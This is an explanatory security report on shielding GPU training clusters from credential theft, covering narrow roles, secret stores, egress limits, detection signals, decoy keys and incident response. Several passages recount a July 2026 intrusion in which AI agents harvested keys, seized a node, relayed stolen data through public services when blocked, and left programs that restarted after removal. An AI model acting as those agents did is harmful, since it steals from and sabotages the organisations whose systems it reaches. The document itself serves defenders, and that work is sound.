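Some secrets, such as a key for an outside experiment tracker, have no temporary substitute. The company can keep them in a secret store, a service that checks a job's identity before releasing a secret to it. The job fetches the key when it needs it instead of keeping it in an environment variable, so helper programs don't inherit it. The company can also replace the key in one place, and the store records each request.

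This matters most for flaws that let an outsider read files without running a program. Delinea argues that such a flaw exposes at least the full set of credentials stored on the machine, and that most companies have never measured that set. In July 2026, an attacker used a flaw of this kind to read AWS keys and a database password from Hugging Face's worker.

Some stores can also create a credential on request, such as a database login that expires after the job. Delinea, which sells such a store, says its temporary AWS credentials last 15 minutes by default. It acknowledges that the store still needs its own permanent credentials to create temporary ones, but a company using the store then has far fewer places to protect.

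A secret store must be available whenever a job restarts, or the company's 16 training nodes will stand idle. It also can't distinguish a job's requests from those of malicious code running inside the job. Datadog notes that the Shai-Hulud malware collects secrets from cloud secret stores, and the attacker who entered through a marimo notebook in May 2026 did the same. Each job's identity should therefore give access only to that job's secrets, which rules out a shared collection like Hugging Face's 136 keys.

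### Credentials that work only from the company's network

A company can stop copied credentials from working elsewhere by adding a bucket rule that refuses requests from outside its own network or accounts, even when the credentials are valid. Cloud providers call a set of such rules a data perimeter.

Restricting where credentials can be used from would have made a difference in July 2026. According to Delinea, the agents used the node role's credentials from computers at two outside hosting companies. Hugging Face's systems did not take into account where those requests came from, and the company has since committed to enforcing restrictions on request origin more strictly.

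Datadog found that 55% of organisations on AWS use data perimeters, up from 40% in 2025. That count is generous, because it includes any organisation with a single policy containing one relevant condition. Most of these organisations protect individual buckets. Very few use either of the two kinds of rule that can cover all their accounts at once (2.3% and 0.4%), so a new bucket may have no protection until someone adds it.

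The rule can also block legitimate work. An engineer at home, a second GPU provider or a cloud service acting for the company may connect from outside the network, and each will need an exception. The rule doesn't stop an intruder on the node, who is already inside the network and can copy the model to the node, then send it out. The extra step takes time and creates unusual traffic, which gives the company a chance to notice.

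Galluzzo and Regenscheid also describe proof of possession, which ties a token to a private key on the machine that received it. If a thief can't copy that key, the token is useless elsewhere, but the thief could still use the token and key from the machine itself.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

An intruder who has collected credentials has to get them off the node. A training job needs to reach only a few places, such as the bucket, the image registry and the monitoring service, so the company can block all other outbound connections.

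Jobs that install packages from the internet when they start will then fail, so the company will have to include the packages in the image or run its own package server. If its production jobs never install packages in running pods, a single installation also becomes a useful warning. Sharma and Sedai say that large clusters do this thousands of times a day and that security teams have learned to ignore it.

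A list of permitted destinations offers much less protection if it includes large public services. According to noze, the agents at Hugging Face sent data through paste sites, a service for capturing web requests, and datasets on the hub, rather than setting up a server of their own. When a direct connection was blocked, they relayed traffic through a public application hosted on Hugging Face. All of these sites have good reputations, so a filter that blocks known malicious addresses would have let the traffic through. The example company could block the hub entirely if it kept its own copy of the base model.

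Cloud storage creates a similar opening. A thief can rent a bucket from the same provider, and a firewall that allows traffic to the provider's storage service will also allow uploads to that bucket. The company can close this route by adding a rule to its network connection to the storage service that allows access only to the company's own buckets. Datadog found data-perimeter rules on such connections at 19% of organisations.

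Inference nodes have to send responses to customers, so limits on outgoing connections won't stop a leak if a flaw causes the server to include a secret in a response.

### The example company before and after

Suppose the example company set up its cluster in a hurry. All 56 nodes share one role, which can read and write every bucket. Every job also receives the same secrets, including an engineer's Hugging Face write token, a registry login that can replace images, an experiment-tracker key and a key for a hosted model.

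The company then adopts the measures above, running one job per node, blocking pods from the metadata service, and removing the storage driver's right to create pods. The table shows what an intruder with full control of one training node could reach in each case.

| Resource | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Read and overwrite all | Read the one in use |
| Checkpoints | Read and overwrite every job's | Read and overwrite this job's |
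| Released models | Read and overwrite all | No access |
| Customer records and backups | Read and overwrite all | No access |
| Base model | Read and overwrite the company's copy, if it has one | Read the company's copy |
| Hugging Face hub | Read what the engineer can read, overwrite what the engineer can change | No access |
| Container images | Read and replace all | Read those the node may pull |
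| Experiment tracker | Whatever the shared key allows | One project, if the service offers such a limit |
| Hosted models | Use at the company's expense | No access |

The redesign does little to protect the model in training. An intruder can still copy the dataset in use and the latest checkpoint, which may be more valuable than any released model.

The improvement is much larger for overwriting. Before the change, one compromised training node could replace the model on all 40 inference nodes and plant a program in the image that every node runs. Afterwards, a compromised node can ruin or alter only its own job. A backdoor in that job's model could still reach customers, but only if the company approved the model for release.

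### How much would these measures have helped?

The next table applies the measures to four earlier cases. Nobody is known to have misused Microsoft's storage link, so the last column describes what an attacker could have done.

| Measure | ShadowRay | LiteLLM | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Microsoft's storage link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | Limited: copied cloud credentials would have expired | Limited, for the same reason | Limited: no AWS keys in the environment and no reusable network key | No effect: the link was for outsiders |
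| One narrow role per job | Limited to what the cluster's jobs needed | Limited to what each job needed | Limited: the storage driver could not have created pods | Limited: a link to one folder would have kept other files private |
| Separate publishing role and machine | Limited: no write tokens to find | Might have stopped the malicious release | Little effect | A read-only link would have stopped changes to the models |
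| Narrow Hugging Face tokens | Limited: stolen tokens could not have overwritten models | Limited, for victims with such tokens | Little effect: any user can upload a dataset | No effect |
| Secrets fetched when needed | Limited: fewer secrets in the environment | Limited, for the same reason | Limited: no database password in the environment | No effect |
| Network-bound credentials | Limited: attackers would have had to work through the cluster | Stopped outside use of cloud credentials, but not of other keys | Stopped outside use of the node's role, but not movement inside | Stopped, but the public could not have used the link either |
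| Limits on outgoing traffic | Limited: attackers could still read job output in the dashboard | Probably stopped: the data went to the attackers' own server | Limited: the agents used Hugging Face's own service | No effect |

Closing the dashboard to the internet would have stopped ShadowRay, but none of these measures would have, because the attackers could submit jobs and use whatever access Ray had. Microsoft's researchers could also have managed without a new system, by creating a read-only link that covered only one folder and expired soon.

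Installing only package versions at least a day old would have been the easiest defence against the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI offered for less than an hour. Datadog recommends such a waiting period, but found that 60% of organisations were running at least one package version released within the previous 24 hours. Waiting also delays security fixes, and the median number of serious known flaws in a cloud service rose from 4 to 16 between February and November 2026, so companies should exempt urgent fixes from the waiting period.

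The July intrusion is the best evidence that narrow permissions work. Delinea counts five controls that stopped the agents at some point. Four were decisions about access and one was the check on web addresses. None depended on a person noticing the attack in time. Delinea sells access controls, but it based its count on Hugging Face's own account.

### Practical objections

A six-week job can run on credentials that last an hour if its software renews them, as it does for role credentials, but not if it relies on a copy in an environment variable. marimo's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a notebook platform that offers both environment variables and a source of fresh credentials, and a long job needs that source.

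Hugging Face explains that the hub's one-hour tokens don't renew themselves, so a long job has to repeat the exchange. This would rarely affect the example company, because its job contacts the hub only when it starts and should finish the download well within an hour.

Some companies rent GPUs from providers that have no roles, or none that their storage provider recognises. They may still be able to avoid a permanent key, because workload identity requires only an issuer that the storage provider trusts. marimo's platform acts as its own issuer and exchanges short-lived tokens for temporary credentials at AWS or CoreWeave, a GPU and storage provider. The issuer's signing key needs strong protection, because a thief could use it to forge identities for every job.

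If the storage provider doesn't accept outside credential issuers, the company can use a storage key limited to one folder and replace it after each job. It can also use a machine outside the GPU cloud to create short-lived signed links to individual input files.

Shared research clusters are harder to fix. Hundreds of people may use the same nodes, and the software that schedules jobs may record which researcher submitted a job without giving the job its own identity. The cluster's staff can set up a separate transfer machine that downloads models and uploads results, so that tokens never reach the GPU nodes, but researchers then can't fetch a forgotten file mid-job. If that is unacceptable, giving each project its own fine-grained token, in a file that only the file's owner can read, limits what a thief gets.

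Narrow permissions slow people down. A job that lacks a permission fails, and a Hugging Face token that is waiting for approval can't open the organisation's repositories. The delays are worst during early experiments, when a researcher's needs change from day to day. The company can give researchers a separate cloud account with broad permissions and nothing valuable in it, and apply the strict rules to jobs that use customer data or produce models for release.

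### Official guidance

Governments have published several documents on AI security since 2025, but most address AI systems in general. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), published by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced advice from US agencies and international partners on protecting the data that companies use to train and run AI.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NZ, introduces joint guidance on the AI supply chain, including models, software and hardware. According to TechInformed, the guidance calls for least privilege. It treats most infrastructure risks as the same as those in conventional systems, but adds that the drivers and firmware of AI chips give attackers more to target. This is consistent with the flaws Wiz found in NVIDIA's toolkit.

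In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on AI agents that recommends short-lived credentials over long-lived secrets. The guidance is relevant to any company that runs agents on its GPU nodes.

The NIST draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid is more specific. Besides the one-hour limit for tokens, it recommends replacing signing keys at least every 30 days if a cloud provider uses them for several customers, every three months if it uses them for one customer, and every year if the system is on an agency's own premises. For the most sensitive federal systems, it requires dedicated hardware to protect the keys. NIST accepted comments until 30 January 2026. Private companies don't have to follow the draft, but its limits are a reasonable starting point for them.

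NIST is also preparing AI versions of its main catalogue of security controls. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a planned version for AI developers, which is the most relevant to a training cluster. The title dates from October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By then, NIST had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so companies that train language models didn't yet have a finished set of controls to follow.

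## How is a theft noticed, and what follows?

Requests made with a stolen credential are valid and carry the job's own identity, so a defender has to examine their source, contents and timing. Unusual requests are easier to spot on a GPU node than on an engineer's laptop, because a job that reads one dataset and saves a checkpoint every two hours makes requests in a very regular pattern.

### Signals that separate a thief from a job

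A role's credentials should appear only on machines that have the role. If they turn up elsewhere, someone has copied them. GuardDuty, AWS's monitoring service, raises an alert when requests with such credentials come from outside AWS or from another AWS account. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists innocent causes for these alerts. An engineer may have copied the credentials for a test, and some companies send their cloud traffic through an office gateway, which makes the traffic look external.

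If requests from the same outside address continue, GuardDuty eventually classifies them as expected and stops raising the alert, so a company that ignores the first warning may never get another about the same thief. The list of covered credentials includes those from EC2 machines, ECS containers and Lambda, a service that runs short programs, but it doesn't name roles assigned to individual Kubernetes pods. A company that uses pod identities should have an engineer use their credentials from an outside address to test whether this raises an alert.

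Unfamiliar requests are another sign. A thief often doesn't know what a stolen key gives access to and starts by listing machines, roles or secrets, which a training job doesn't need to do. GuardDuty compares each request with the identity's usual operations and locations. For storage, it can also check whether the number of files requested is unusual, as AWS (2022) announced. That could catch a thief who copies a whole folder of datasets, but one who downloads the current model once makes the same request as an inference node that has just restarted.

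Changes to released models are easier to judge because the company knows its own release schedule. If only the publishing machine may write to the storage that holds released models, a write by any other identity should trigger an alert, as should a write by the publishing machine when no release is due.

| Signal | Where to look | On by default? | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role credentials used away from their machine | Cloud request log, GuardDuty alerts | The log yes, the alerts no | Office gateway, engineer's test |
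| Requests to list machines, roles or secrets | Cloud request log | Yes | New tool or job |
| A released model overwritten | File-level storage log | No | Urgent release |
| Unusually many files read | File-level storage log | No | Many nodes restarting |
| A pod reading Secrets or requesting new tokens | Kubernetes audit log | Depends on the provider | Cluster management software |
| A hub token used from a new place | No entry in Hugging Face's audit log | No | Engineer travelling |

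### Logs that somebody has to switch on

AWS records reads, writes and deletions of individual files only if the customer asks for it, and charges extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Google Cloud customers also have to enable the equivalent logs, according to *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. A company that turns them on after a theft can't recover the earlier requests, so it won't know which files the thief read or replaced.

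Logging everything could be expensive for a training cluster that constantly reads small files, but AWS lets customers limit logging to particular folders and to writes. The example company could log every request to its released models, which its nodes read only when they start, and log only writes to its datasets. It would then have no record of somebody copying a dataset. GuardDuty's optional storage protection could partly fill this gap, since it monitors file requests in all of an account's buckets, according to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection*.

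Logs for hosted models have a similar gap. The security company Permiso investigated several organisations whose stolen AWS credentials had given thieves access to language models. None had enabled full logging, so they couldn't see the thieves' prompts or the models' outputs, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends combining signals from Kubernetes nodes with the cluster's records. A program that searches environment variables for secrets is suspicious, and more so if the same pod then reads Kubernetes Secrets, requests tokens for other service accounts or creates a pod with full access to a node. The agents in Hugging Face's clusters did all of these things in July 2026.

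### What Hugging Face's audit log shows

Organisations on Hugging Face's Team and Enterprise plans get an audit log that records the member, action, time, location and anonymised network address for each event. But the events listed in Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* are mostly administrative, such as creating or deleting a repository, changing its settings, adding a member or approving a token. The list has no event for uploading or downloading a file, or for routine use of a token.

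If a thief used a stolen write token to replace a model, the change would appear in the repository's version history under the token owner's name, but not in the audit log. A thief who only downloaded private models would leave no entry in either record. Hugging Face sells request-level download logs as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan. Because it anonymises them, they may show that someone took a model but not whose token was used.

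The hub therefore does little to help a company notice that a token is being used from a new location. If the nodes instead fetch models from the company's own storage bucket, the bucket's log can record the address each request came from.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a secret that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it suggests an intrusion. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys automatically, credits Spitzner with formalising the idea, which also covers fake accounts, files and database records. Rapid7's *Early Warning Detectors Using AWS Access Keys as Honeytokens* (2016) describes the version most useful on a GPU node, a real AWS key with no permissions. A thief who tries it gets nothing, and the attempt appears in the owner's log. Bourke and Grzelak's *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* explains a system that the software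 company Atlassian later built to distribute such keys in large numbers.

The alarm is valuable because the decoy credential has no normal use. Nobody has to decide whether a request looks normal, which is the main difficulty with real credentials.

An administrator who puts a decoy AWS key on a training node has to store it under a name that no job requests. If the key is where AWS's software library looks by default, the training job will pick it up, fail and set off the alarm. A Hugging Face token would make a poor decoy because the audit log doesn't record its use.

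Decoys can also miss a theft or reveal it late. An intruder who takes only the instance role's credentials never touches them, and a thief who copies a decoy may not try it for weeks. *PHANTOM* notes that earlier research on decoys in cloud systems didn't test them against modern automated scanners, so it's unclear how often a thief's software would recognise a decoy and avoid it.

### How quickly do people try leaked keys?

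Several companies have deliberately published working AWS keys to time how quickly attackers would use them. Clutch Security spread keys across code-hosting sites, package indexes and forums in 2024. Attackers used those on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes and those on PyPI within hours, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). They took one to five days to use keys on GitLab, Reddit and several other sites. Nobody used the keys on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages.

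ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a very different result for npm from a test by the company Cybenari. Someone used a credential within 60 seconds on npm, compared with 119 seconds on PyPI and 127 on GitHub. The two tests can't both describe npm in general, and a handful of keys is too few to tell which is more accurate. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, which describes a third test, reports an average of 17 minutes before the first attempt and a minimum of nine.

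For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put one key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories and made the repositories public for periods from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The first use came after six minutes, and no outsider reached the keys that were public for only 60 seconds. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, including 38 times after the repository was private again, so hiding a leaked key does not remove the need to replace it.

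One operation accounted for 126 of those 139 uses, and only five of the 139 went further than checking that a key worked. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a similar test in which almost all the attempts on GitHub came from a single company. The headline times therefore measure how fast automated scanners find a key, and some of those scanners belong to security firms. Codatus was preparing to sell a monitoring product when it published its results, though its breakdown makes the danger look smaller.

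Serious misuse of an exposed key can begin long after someone first tests it. Permiso also published a key as bait. People tried it within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts, according to SC Media.

Cloud providers watch for public leaks too, but they don't always act quickly. GitHub's scanner reported Codatus's keys to AWS, which restricted them 4.5 to 9 hours after the repositories became public. Clutch found that this restriction blocks only some actions, so the attackers in its test could still explore the account and try to gain more access. A thief who copies a key from a GPU node has no reason to publish it, so scanners of public sites won't alert the owner.

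### What to do, and in what order

Suppose GuardDuty reports that someone outside AWS is using the role of one of the example company's training nodes. An engineer finds a malicious package on the node and deletes it. The package can no longer collect secrets, but those already stolen still work, any altered model is still in the bucket, and the thief may have created more keys or accounts. The agents at Hugging Face also installed programs that restarted after removal.

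The company should first cut the node off from the network and detach its role. It also has to pause the job, because the cluster manager may otherwise restart it on another node with the same package. Leaving the node switched on preserves its memory, which may show what the intruder collected.

Next, the company ends the role's live sessions. On AWS, this adds a rule that rejects all of the role's credentials issued before a cutoff, set about 30 seconds ahead to give the change time to spread. Credentials issued after the cutoff still work, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, so isolation has to come first. The rule also stops every legitimate job that uses the role until the job gets new credentials. If all 56 nodes shared one role, the company would have to interrupt its customers to stop one thief, and some managers would hesitate to do that.

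Ending sessions doesn't disable permanent keys, because the rule applies only to temporary credentials. If a thief has already used a permanent key to take on a role, replacing the key doesn't end that session, which can last up to 12 hours. The company therefore has to end the sessions and replace the keys. In routine rotation, an administrator leaves the old key working until every program has the new one, but after a theft it is safer to disable the old key at once and accept some failed jobs. The new secrets must stay off the compromised node, or the intruder may get those too.

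The list of keys to replace should include everything the intruder could read, even if the logs show no use of it. If the intruder controlled the whole node, the list should include the secrets of every pod on it. In May 2026, a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, exposed government credentials in a public GitHub repository. The repository came down within hours, but Ayrey reports in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days* that one of the keys in it, which gave write access to the agency's code on GitHub, still worked two days after the press reported the leak.

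The company also replaces any signing key the intruder could read, and outsiders who stored the matching public key may have to update their copies. In December 2023, a security researcher told GitHub about a flaw that exposed the environment variables of one of its containers. GitHub fixed the flaw that day and began replacing every credential it might have exposed. Three weeks later, GitHub (2024) asked anyone who had stored a copy of its public keys to check that their systems used the new ones.

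Once the thief is shut out, the company can list everything the stolen identity had permission to change, including models, datasets, checkpoints, container images, code and scheduled scripts. File-level logs shorten the work by showing what the identity changed, but without them everything on the list is suspect. Engineers then compare the hashes of released models and approved datasets with those recorded at approval.

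Checkpoints are harder to deal with because nobody approves each one. The safest choice is to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the intrusion. At the rate Lablup's cluster saved them, an intrusion of four and a half days would mean discarding about 48 checkpoints and all the training since the last safe one. A company that can't date the intrusion may have to restart the run from the beginning.

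The company rebuilds the nodes last, from an image it has checked. A rebuilt inference node immediately loads whatever model is in the bucket, so rebuilding before checking the model files could put the thief's version into service on all 40 machines.

### How long do stolen secrets stay useful?

Many owners never replace a leaked secret. GitGuardian found that 64% of leaked secrets from 2022 still worked in January 2026, down only slightly from nearly 70% a year earlier. Its figures by year of leak show a similarly slow decline, from about 77% of secrets leaked in 2025 to 70% of those from 2024 and 66% of those from 2023. Owners who replace a secret seem mostly to do it in the first year.

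These figures cover only secrets that a scanner can test. GitGuardian says no automatic test exists for 46% of critical secrets, so a company that deals only with secrets confirmed as working would miss them. The figures also come from public leaks, where the owner may be warned. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), which found 1,748 working keys on public websites, notes that Google Cloud and Azure automatically disable leaked keys or notify their owners. An owner gets no such notice when a malicious package steals a key from a GPU node.

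Many victims of the March 2026 LiteLLM theft could not have learned of it until August, when researchers linked the stolen data to particular companies. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) warned that thieves might wait before using what they had stolen, and advised companies to revoke every credential that had ever passed through LiteLLM. The attack reported in October relied on a LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked. A company that installed an affected version should still replace its keys, even if it is not on a list of victims.

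### Do AI agents leave time to respond?

Some recent attacks moved too fast for a person to stop. In November 2025, an attacker found AWS keys in a public bucket that held data for the victim's AI models. With language models doing much of the work, the attacker had full administrative control in under ten minutes, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. A responder has to read the alert, check for an innocent cause and find out what the identity can do, which could easily take more than ten minutes, while copying the example company's model takes only two.

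The July intrusion at Hugging Face, however, left enough time for a person to step in. According to Schneier on Security, the recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. But almost ten hours passed between the agents' first use of the cluster's control interface and their takeover of a node.

It was also a Saturday. Hugging Face wrote the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the agents probably went unnoticed for most of the weekend. As one of its repairs, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The delay in detection seems to have depended at least as much on staffing and alerting as on the speed of the agents.

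Failed attempts also leave traces. Elastic points out that the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed skilled steps with malformed commands. Careful human intruders leave fewer traces. But thousands of failures produce thousands of alerts, and Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's warning that agents give defenders more evidence to interpret. Hugging Face used AI to sort its alerts and then to analyse the attack log, which took hours instead of days. The hosted models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open model on its own machines. Other companies would do well to have such a model ready before an attack.

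People probably can't prevent the first theft by a fast agent, but they can often stop it from spreading. The example company can automate the steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. Isolating one of its 40 inference nodes removes 2.5% of its serving capacity. Isolating one training node stops all 16, but if the job saves checkpoints as often as Lablup's did, a false alarm wastes little more than two hours of training plus restart time. The use of a decoy key is strong enough evidence to justify either step without waiting for a person. Revoking a role that many jobs share, or replacing a signing key, can stop the whole service, so a person should make that decision. The company therefore needs someone with that authority on call at weekends.
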